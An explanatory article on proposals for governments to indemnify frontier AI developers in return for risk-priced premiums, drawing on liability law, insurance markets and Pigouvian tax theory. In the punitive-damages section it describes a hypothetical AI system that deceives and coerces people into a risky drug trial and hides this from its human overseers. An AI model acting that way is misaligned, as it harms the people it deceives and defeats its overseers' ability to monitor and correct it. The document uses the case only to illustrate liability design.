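# Government indemnification of frontier AI developers with risk-priced premiums

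## What is a government indemnity, and why propose one for AI?

A government indemnity is a promise by the state to pay another party's legal liabilities. The best-known examples cover nuclear accidents. Some scholars propose indemnifying frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each developer would pay the state a risk-priced premium, which rises and falls with the expected loss that developer creates. No government has adopted such a program for AI.

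The proposal responds to a weakness in ordinary liability law. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to avoid it. But a developer could conceivably cause a loss (by helping someone start a pandemic, say) that exceeds its assets and insurance combined. Beyond that point, liability gives the developer no further reason to prevent greater harm, because a bankrupt company loses the same amount whether it did $200 billion of damage or $2 trillion.

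### Why lawsuits lose force above a company's assets

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. Liability law shifts some of that cost back to whoever caused it, but only up to what that party can pay.

Suppose a roofer uses a gas torch on a building worth $600,000, with a 1 percent chance of burning it down. A helper with a fire extinguisher would remove the danger for $2,000. The expected loss is 1 percent of $600,000, or $6,000, so the helper is worth hiring. But the roofer owns only $50,000, which is the most a court can take. The roofer's own expected loss is therefore $500, and it is cheaper to skip the helper. This is called the judgment-proof problem. A firm ignores the part of a possible loss that exceeds its assets because it can't be made to pay it. If an accident has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, and the firm's assets *A* are smaller than *L*, the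 firm faces an expected cost of *pA* while society faces *pL*. Liability does not make the firm account for the difference, *p*(*L* − *A*).

Insurance can close this gap or widen it. The roofer has little reason to buy full cover, since a fair premium (the price of the insurance) would be $6,000 and the roofer's own expected loss is $500. Suppose the building's owner requires it anyway, and the insurer charges every roofer the same premium. The helper then saves the roofer nothing, so the roofer takes even less care. This loss of care when someone else bears the cost of an accident is called moral hazard.

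One standard remedy is a retention, or deductible, which is the first part of a loss and is paid by the insured. It does little here because a $10,000 retention costs the roofer only $100 in expectation, far less than a helper costs. A premium that tracks the risk works much better. If the insurer charges $6,000 for torch work without a helper and almost nothing with one, the roofer hires the helper.

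The example is generous in one respect, which is that the insurer can easily see whether the helper is there. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists monitoring alongside deductibles and individually priced premiums among the tools that insurers use against moral hazard, together with refusing cover and refusing to pay when a policyholder breaks the terms. Trout's argument is that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover itself creates. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.)

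How far the judgment-proof problem applies to frontier developers depends on the size of the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash has every reason to avoid a $5 billion or even a $50 billion accident. Its owners would also lose the value of the business itself, which the cash figure leaves out. But Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and after a disaster those suppliers could compete with victims for the same money. The problem is therefore mostly about extreme losses for the richest developers, but it starts at much smaller losses for a developer with fewer assets.

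### Five arrangements that are easy to confuse

The state can address this gap in several ways, and people often use the names for them loosely. "Backstop" is the broadest term and covers any public promise, priced or not, to bear losses above what private parties can pay. The table distinguishes an indemnity from four similar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays whom | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
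| Indemnity | The state pays the developer's legal liabilities, either to the developer or directly to victims | After a judgment or settlement, under a promise the state made beforehand |
| Public insurance | The developer pays premiums to a state insurer, which pays covered claims | Premiums at regular intervals; claims after a loss, up to the policy's limit |
| Public reinsurance | The state pays private insurers, who pay the developer's claims | Once the insurers' own losses pass an agreed threshold |
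| Cap on liability | The developer pays victims up to the cap, and nobody pays them the rest | After a judgment |
| Bailout | The state pays the developer, its creditors or its victims | After a loss, with no binding promise and no premium beforehand |

An indemnity can be free to the recipient. If the state charges for it, it is hard to distinguish from public insurance, and the remaining difference is mostly legal form. An insurer issues policies and normally holds reserves, while a government can simply promise to pay and rely on its power to tax. The AI proposals fall on the boundary between indemnity and public insurance.

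People confuse indemnities with liability caps because both reduce what the developer pays. Under an indemnity, victims still receive compensation, which taxpayers may fund, whereas a cap leaves victims to bear any losses above it. One statute can contain both, as the US law on nuclear accidents does.

The state agrees to an indemnity before a loss but to a bailout only afterwards, so it has charged nothing for the bailout and set no safety conditions. A developer that expects a rescue may still take less care, an effect known as charity hazard.

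### What private insurers cover in late 2026

The case for a government indemnity would be weak if private insurers could cover the whole loss at a price that tracked the risk, but insurers are currently pulling back from covering AI. The fullest account is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

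Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. Most corporate policies in force predate the spread of generative AI and do not mention it. Insurers and clients generally read them as covering AI losses. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a split market with no clear standard. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

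These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. The developers themselves are less well insured relative to the harm they might do. Specialist AI policies top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, by CSIS's account. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not meet the full cost. That settlement, over books and with nobody injured, was about five times OpenAI's reported cover. Policies of this size are small compared with cash holdings like Anthropic's, so they barely change what a victim could collect.

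One reason insurers hold back is capital. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes insurance capacity as a scarce resource, because an insurer with highly volatile losses must keep more money in reserve. AI losses could be very volatile because thousands of businesses build on the same few models. One failure could produce thousands of claims at once, and the usual method of pooling unrelated risks would not work.

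The other reasons concern information. Insurers have long judged new risks by the nine criteria of the Berliner framework. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of them outright: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry. Insurers have no long record of accidents from which to estimate how often they happen. They also can't easily see which models a client runs or whether the client's advertised safety controls exist.

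The shortage of AI insurance may ease. Semafor, reporting on it in October 2025, pointed to cyber insurance, where insurers took heavy losses in the 2010s and then raised premiums, narrowed cover and used better data. But the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, by CSIS's estimate, and AI is spreading much faster. Experience also helps most with losses that recur, so insurers probably can't learn to price a catastrophe that has never happened by waiting for claims.

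On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). In discussing the technology itself, the filing refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

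Companies write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list everything. The warning also includes no probability or dollar figure. Still, a leading developer, with access to its own policies and the brokers who arranged them, told investors in a legal filing that insurance might not cover the worst case.

### US liability for catastrophic AI harm

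An indemnity covers a developer's legal liabilities, so its value depends on what the developer would otherwise owe. In the United States, that liability is unsettled. The Trump administration favors existing liability law over new safety rules, a position that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have defended. Yet Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by an AI agent or how careful a developer has to be. Responsibility is also hard to divide, since both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

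Under the ordinary rules, a victim generally has to prove either that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that a product was defective. Either could be difficult to prove when experts disagree about what counts as reasonable care in training a model. For a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts instead apply strict liability, under which whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

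The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants state legislatures to put frontier AI in that category. In July 2026 it published a model bill, Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It applies to companies that have conducted a training run above a set amount of computation (10²⁶ operations, in brackets so that each state can choose its own figure) and that control a model capable of catastrophic harm. Any of the following would count as catastrophic:

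- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a long series of small harms could qualify.

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover the others' shares from them. This helps a little with the judgment-proof problem because it puts several companies' assets behind one claim. Businesses and individuals who only use a model would face no liability under the act, and developers could not shift liability to them by contract.

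The bill's ban on shifting liability voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the act. Read literally, the ban covers insurance policies and perhaps a contractual indemnity from the state. The bill's findings suggest that it targets only developers' contracts with businesses that build on their models, but a legislature that wanted insurance to play a part would need to say so.

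Strict liability also has a more basic limit. It changes what a court can award but does not increase a developer's ability to pay. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets, and it creates no compensation fund. A company in Anthropic's position would pay for a $2 billion loss, so it would have good reason to take care beforehand. If the loss were $2 trillion, victims would win a judgment that the company could not pay.

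Supporters of a priced indemnity think it could address that second case, because a company can pay a premium while it is still solvent, before anyone is hurt. If the premium reflects the full expected loss, including the part above the company's assets, the developer pays for risks that no lawsuit could make it pay for, and a safer developer pays less. Cristian Trout's proposed program aims to do this with the state as insurer of last resort, covering losses that no private insurer will.

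Critics fear that a government may be no better at pricing the risk of extreme losses from AI than private insurers, which have stayed away largely because they cannot price it. If the government set the premium too low, or charged careful and careless developers the same, taxpayers would bear the extreme losses, and developers would be less cautious because they would have less fear of ruin.

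## How would the proposed AI programs work?

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes the AI Disaster Insurance Program. To price the risk of extreme losses, the government would ask the people who know most about it, including the developers, and pay them for informative answers.

### A fee for every large training run

Developers would have to join if they train a model with more than a set amount of effective compute, which is the number of operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half as many operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁶. A threshold in raw operations, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would exempt increasingly capable models as training became more efficient.

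To set the fee, the government needs to know how much harm each possible disaster would do and how likely it is. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the harm. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps once a year, of experts inside and outside government. They would estimate, for example, how likely a given disaster is within a given period for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Developers would have to take part, but most respondents would be independent experts. A payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum is meant to encourage honesty by rewarding answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted.

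Trout does not give a formula for the fee, beyond recommending that it depend on effective compute. The simplest version would add up the expected losses:

fee(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *H*

Here *x* is the effective compute of the training run, *p*(*x*) is the surveyed probability of one disaster, and *H* is the agency's estimate of its harm. Suppose respondents think a run of a certain size has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion power grid failure. The fee is $1 billion for the pandemic plus $500 million for the grid, or $1.5 billion. If the true chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the fee should have been $10.5 billion. People are not good at telling such small probabilities apart, so errors this large seem quite possible.

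The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, so a developer would know the cost of a run before starting it. A developer that had skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model, and one that had joined several in a row might get a small discount. The government would also influence safety work through its choice of questions, since developers would learn which risks they had to reduce to lower their fees. (Whether a fee based on compute rewards care, or only smaller training runs, is a separate problem.)

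Trout would include a sunset clause, as Congress did for terrorism insurance and in the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. The program could expire on a set date, or developers could take on more of the risk as they became able to manage it.

Trout describes what developers would pay in much more detail than what the state would pay. The proposal sets no ceiling on the government's payments and does not define the event that triggers them. These gaps hardly matter for the very worst disasters because, as Trout points out, governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning they could not pay the damages. The fee would then work only as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others, and Trout offers this as another way of describing the program.

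### Why the state would deal with developers directly

The government could instead reinsure private insurers, as it does for terrorism. Trout prefers an indemnity because it lets the government influence the developer's incentives directly. Under reinsurance, an insurer might spread the government's risk-based charge evenly across its customers, so a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one.

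In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) also proposed making developers strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, even if another company had deployed the model. A statute might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of biological or other weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure.

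The main argument for exclusive developer liability is that the developer can usually prevent the harm most cheaply, and increasingly so as models grow more autonomous and the businesses using them understand them less. Having one liable party also reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their limited capacity on a few policies. It helps the fee program too, because the government would have to survey and charge only a few well-informed companies. The drawback is that users would have less reason to be careful. For example, a bank decides which accounts an AI agent can reach, but it would not have to pay victims if that decision contributed to a disaster.

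Trout would cap the developer's liability to keep insurance affordable. A cap well above the developer's assets would do little to encourage carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the developer also has to carry insurance, more money is available to pay claims than before. Mandatory insurance would also correct for a form of the winner's curse, in which the companies that lead the industry tend to be the ones that most underestimate its risks. Trout thought that a cap far above $200 billion, for example, would do little to increase care and would mostly reduce activity. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash is already about two-thirds of that figure, so a cap well above a developer's assets would probably have to be higher today.

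### Returning the fees to safety research

Developers could lower their fees by making their models safer, but much of the research they need is a public good. If one company discovers how to stop models from helping with bioweapons, its competitors benefit too, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Trout would use the fees to help fund this research through quadratic financing, a matching rule that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl set out in 2019.

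Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and developers would give money to the ones they wanted. The government would then top up each project until its total funding *F* equaled the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions *c*:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If five developers give $1 million each, the square roots of their contributions, in millions of dollars, add up to 5, and the project receives the square of that sum, $25 million. The developers provide $5 million of this and the government provides $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, squaring the square root gives $5 million again, so the government adds nothing. The rule favors research that many developers want over research that helps only one.

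This formula is used because it makes each developer act as if it cared about the others' benefits. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots of the contributions. An extra dollar from developer *i* raises the project's funding by *S*/√*cᵢ* dollars, which is $5 in the example with five contributors. The developer keeps giving until its last dollar brings it exactly one dollar of benefit. If *vᵢ* is what it gains from each additional dollar of project funding, it stops when *vᵢ* = √*cᵢ*/*S*. The values of *vᵢ* then add up to 1 across all the developers, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to the group, and the group would not gain from funding either more or less research.

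But because the group contains only developers, the public's benefit from safer models enters the calculation only if safety research lowers the developers' fees or expected liability. If the survey misprices the risk, quadratic financing will fund the wrong amount of research, and perhaps the wrong projects.

The rule is also open to cheating. A developer that secretly splits its $5 million among five shell companies gets the full $20 million match. Developers could agree to support one another's projects to increase the match. Trout calls for basic defenses against both problems. The government would also need to cap its spending, because the match grows roughly with the square of the number of contributors. Ten contributors giving $1 million each would attract a $90 million match. Trout finds the available studies consistent with the theory but wants more tests.

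### Punitive damages for near misses

The main alternative to a fee is to change what courts award. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the same judgment-proof problem as Trout. Weil would have developers pay for the risk of catastrophe earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages to cover the catastrophe that did not happen.

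Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagined an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

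The example leaves out the developer's uncertainty, before deploying the system, about whether a near miss will occur and lead to a successful lawsuit. If the developer puts the chance of that at 10 percent, a $2 billion award has an expected cost of $200 million, and the court would need to award $20 billion to make the developer account for the whole risk. Awards of that size could bankrupt a smaller developer, which brings back the judgment-proof problem.

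Trout raised four objections to Weil's plan, concerning the law, the supply of near misses, the competence of courts and the effect on developers. Weil's essay is a reply to other critics (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung), but it discusses many of the same issues.

Trout argues that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, and would require a major shift across all of tort law. Weil concedes that courts normally require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the ordinary damages. In the clinical trial they would be 200 times larger. Weil replies that state courts can change these rules and that legislatures could do so by statute. This works for the malice requirement, but a statute can't override a constitutional limit, so the due process objection remains.

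Trout also thought it might be hard to find smaller harms that correlate with uninsurable ones. Weil agrees that the plan works badly if such warning shots are unlikely, because developers would then have little to fear, but sees no strong reason to think they are unlikely. A July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives Weil some support. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites the breach's weakened safeguards and failed containment as the kind of failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. Still, a catastrophe that came without warning would never lead to punitive damages, whereas Trout's program would have charged for the risk beforehand.

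The two disagree most directly about who should estimate the risk. Trout expected courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable, and to miss much of the available information. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after a system has failed, when how it failed has revealed something about the danger. This is an advantage over a survey taken before training. But two juries could reach very different estimates after similar accidents, while a survey gives every developer the same fee scale.

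Trout's last objection was that punitive damages would be so unclear a signal that developers might prefer to invest in good lawyers. Weil thinks a legislature could make the rules clear in advance, and that developers' behavior depends on the liability they expect. Weil also doubts that a tax on AI risk would do better. A carbon tax works because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fairly transparently. A training fee would have to put a price on how much a particular decision by an AI developer adds to the chance of disaster, which is much harder to estimate.

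By 2026 Weil's own plan had moved closer to public insurance. Weil now wants to require developers to insure against harms that private capital can cover. For larger harms, Weil suggests combining public backstops, punitive damages for near misses, and liability shared among developers.

### Schemes that put private money first

Several other proposals copy the Price-Anderson Act, under which private insurance pays first, the nuclear industry pays next and the government backs both. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) would adapt that model to emerging AI technologies in general, including autonomous vehicles and risk management tools in health care. It is much broader than Trout's program and has a different purpose, since Henson mainly wants victims of an unpredictable technology to be paid while the technology continues to develop. Most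 accidents with a medical tool or a car are small enough for a company to pay for, so the government's role is mainly to make insurance available where insurers can't price the risk. Henson adds a pricing model and government oversight. An earlier article, *‘I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds’* (Henson, 2024), combined strict liability for AI with similar umbrella insurance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) applies the layered model to catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Private sources would cover the first losses, and the government would cover only the excess. The private part could include a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, so frontier developers would in effect insure one another. In return for covering the excess, the government could demand security measures, transparency and premium contributions. It could also run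 classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks and give insurers summary scores. No private evaluator could produce these scores.

The paper has 37 authors, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim. Trout and colleagues call the discussion of catastrophes preliminary and leave a full treatment to a future paper. They also call the proportions of their coverage layers illustrative.

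Gregory Allen's July paper for CSIS proposes a federal backstop above private and industry layers. Allen sketches these layers as about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. He wants Congress to prepare the program now but introduce it in stages, after a national database of AI incidents has provided some evidence on losses. The law would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies it. Allen cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning, because the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court afterward over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion claim.

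A promise to cover a rare disaster has an expected cost even in years when nothing happens. Allen argues that the backstop will never trigger and will cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable, but that would be true only of the cash paid out.

Some proposals do not involve the state. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes shared residual liability, under which frontier developers would jointly pay for any catastrophic damages that one of them could not cover. This would give them a reason to monitor one another. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss.

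| Design | Who is covered | Who pays for losses | What triggers payment | How the price is set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disaster Insurance Program (Trout) | Developers above an effective-compute threshold | The state, which collects fees beforehand | Undefined | Surveyed probabilities and official estimates of harm |
| Layered scheme (Trout and colleagues) | Frontier developers | Private insurers and the industry, then the state | Left to later work | Insurers price the private layers; the state may ask for contributions |
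| Staged backstop (CSIS) | Insurers and developers | Private retention and an industry pool, then the state | A certified model failure with losses above a threshold | Charges on the industry after a loss fund the middle layer |
| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | Developers that issue bonds | Investors | A court ruling, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | Expected loss times a multiple, adjusted for the developer's safety record |

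Only Trout's 2024 program would have the government itself calculate a charge for the full risk. The layered schemes avoid much of that work by letting private insurers set prices for the lower layers. But those prices reflect only the losses the insurers would pay. An insurer liable for the first $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so the government can learn little from its premium about the risk of extreme losses. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) has this problem too. It combines mandatory private insurance and an industry pool with federal reinsurance for extreme losses, and the state would still have to decide what to charge for the top layer.

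Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. Among the options it compares, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a government backstop highest in capacity for extreme losses but lowest in near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act.

### How Trout's position changed

Trout's more recent work gives private insurance the leading role. The December 2025 article on regulation by insurance recommends requiring only a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. From conversations with insurers, Trout expected the ordinary market to fail at limits much above $500 million. Trout therefore recommends that governments encourage developers to form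 a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't form one.

Trout prefers a mutual because its members have technical knowledge that outside insurers lack, would all benefit from safety research, and would put pressure on careless members, since they share the losses. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) returned to the idea in September in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which proposes a mutual that would enforce standards and review incidents.

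Trout's 2025 article retains the idea of a public program. Trout still describes a well-designed backstop as similar to a Pigouvian tax, but warns that a poorly designed one would create severe moral hazard. Trout suggests that tools such as prediction markets might help the government set premiums, but adds that "considerable work remains to make these viable". Trout was less cautious in 2024, expressing confidence in the theory behind the survey and asking mainly for more testing.

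Kvist, Dattani and Trout work for the same AI insurance company, which could benefit from a mandate to buy insurance. However, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) includes a disclosure that Trout finished the underlying research before joining.

The newer plan also does less to solve the problem that motivated the older one. For a developer as rich as Anthropic, even a $2 billion policy adds almost nothing to what victims could collect. The benefit would have to come from inspections, shared research and the insurer's conditions. Developers would pay no premium for the risk of losses in the hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars unless the government also charged for it.

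## Can a premium work as a tax on risk?

A premium can make a developer more careful even if the state never pays a claim, because the developer pays it every year and can lower it by reducing the risk. Pigouvian taxes work the same way, and economists usually recommend them for pollution, where the harm is continuous and fairly easy to measure. The basic argument also applies to a disaster that has never happened, although that is a harder case.

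### The full-price premium

Suppose a developer spends *x* dollars a year on care, meaning anything that makes a disaster less likely. (In the fee formula for Trout's program, *x* stood for compute.) The annual probability of disaster is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and the disaster would cost other people *L*. The total cost to society is:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

This total is lowest when one more dollar of care would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar, or −*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1, where *p*′(*x*) is the change in probability per extra dollar. If the state agrees to pay the whole loss and charges the developer a premium of *p*(*x*)*L*, the developer's costs are also *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, so the developer's cheapest choice is the best one for society.

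Under liability alone, a developer with assets *A* smaller than *L* faces an expected cost of only *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. It stops spending on care when −*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1, at which point another dollar of care would still reduce expected harm by *L*/*A* dollars. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School who worked out much of this theory, modeled such injurers in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell (2005) notes that they take too little care and also engage in the dangerous activity too often.

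Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Arrangement | Expected annual cost without the measure | Expected annual cost with the measure | Does the developer buy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability alone | $50 million | $225 million | No |
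| Indemnity with a flat $1 billion premium | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| Indemnity with a full risk-priced premium | $1 billion | $700 million | Yes |

The measure prevents $500 million of expected loss a year, for a net gain to society of $300 million. Under liability alone, it saves the developer only $25 million. Under a full-price premium, it cuts the developer's premium from $1 billion to $500 million, which more than covers the measure's cost.

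Liability alone would be enough if the developer had more than $400 billion to lose. A sufficiently valuable company might, counting the business as well as its cash. Liability would fall far short for a $10 trillion disaster, because the harm would be ten times larger but the owners would have no more to lose.

The premium is also much easier to pay than the damages. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that an injurer can often afford a tax on expected harm even when it could never pay for the actual harm. The developer in the example can pay $1 billion a year but not $1 trillion at once. But if the annual chance of disaster were 10 percent, the premium would be $100 billion, which the developer could not afford, and it would have to stop.

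A developer that pays the full premium should not also face liability for the same loss, or it would pay for the first $50 billion twice. The state could instead leave the developer liable up to its assets and charge only for the rest, *p*(*x*)(*L* − *A*). In the example this smaller premium would be $950 million, or $475 million with the measure. Shavell's model favors this kind of split. It deals with injurers who escape lawsuits, and in it the best policy is to apply liability in full and use a tax only for the harm that liability misses. The reason is that liability rewards precautions even when the state can't see them. (How much of the loss an indemnified developer should keep is a later question.)

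### Care and activity

The level of a premium influences how much of an activity a developer undertakes, while its response to care influences how safely the developer does it. In Trout's driving example, the activity level is the number of miles someone drives, and the care level is how cautiously they drive each mile. For a frontier developer, activity might mean the number and size of its training runs, while care includes security, testing and restrictions on what a model can do.

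In the example, a project that earns $100 million a year would go ahead under liability alone because the developer expects to pay only $50 million, even though the expected harm is $1 billion. A flat $1 billion premium would stop it. But that premium would also stop a project that earns $800 million, which would benefit society if the developer bought the safety measure, because the total cost would then be $700 million. A risk-priced premium would stop the first project and let the second go ahead with the safety measure.

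Shavell uses oil tankers to make the same point. If the tax depends only on how much oil a company ships, the company ships less oil. It does not train the crew better, install sonar or hire a pilot boat, because none of these reduces the tax.

A flat tax also treats safe and dangerous companies alike. When the state can't tell them apart, the best flat tax equals their average expected harm. If one developer has a 0.05 percent chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster and another has a 0.15 percent chance, both would pay $1 billion. That would overcharge the safer developer by $500 million, leading it to do too little development, and undercharge the other by the same amount, leading it to do too much.

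The state can lower the level of the premium without weakening the incentive for care. Suppose it charges *p*(*x*)*L* − *R*, where *R* is a rebate that does not depend on the developer's safety record. Each extra dollar spent on care lowers the bill by the same amount as it would without the rebate, so the developer takes the same care but can afford more projects. This might be worth doing because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models, so a full premium could stop a project that would benefit its users by far more than it earns the developer.

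Shavell conjectures that taxes suit pollution better than liability does, because a given amount of a pollutant does similar harm whoever releases it and victims struggle to prove where it came from. He expects liability to work better for most accidents, where precautions matter and vary between injurers. Frontier AI fits neither case neatly, because the risk depends heavily on precautions, as with oil tankers, but the largest losses are far beyond what liability can cover. A premium therefore has to replace the incentive that liability normally provides, by varying with how much care a developer takes.

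### Compute as the base for the fee

Trout criticizes the US government's past fees for nuclear plants because they did not reward safer operation. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant.

Trout's own fee may have the same weakness. It depends on effective compute, and Trout's sample survey question doesn't mention who trained the model or how. If every developer pays on the same scale, careful and careless developers will pay the same amount for runs of the same size.

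A developer's safety work could still lower its fee by lowering the industry's average risk, but most of the savings would go to its competitors. Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example. If one buys the $200 million measure, the average risk falls from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent, and everyone's fee falls from $1 billion to $900 million. The buyer would spend $200 million to save $100 million, so the fee gives it no reason to buy the measure.

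The obvious fix is for the survey to ask about each developer separately. Trout mentions an "individualized" fee when discussing whether to ignore a developer's own answers, so this may be the intention. But the survey would then be much harder to answer, because the independent experts who are supposed to make up most of the respondents would need to know what happens inside each company. The fee scale also stays fixed between surveys, so a developer that improves its safeguards just after one might wait a year for a lower fee. And a fee on each training run can't reflect precautions taken after the run, such as monitoring how people use the model, unless respondents predict them.

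Compute now looks weak even as a measure of activity. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

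Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), citing Kaplan's article and a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Future of Life Institute's model bill all use 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. A fee on raw operations that started at that threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It might still have caught the most powerful ones, since "most" does not rule out that the largest Claude models used more, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread.

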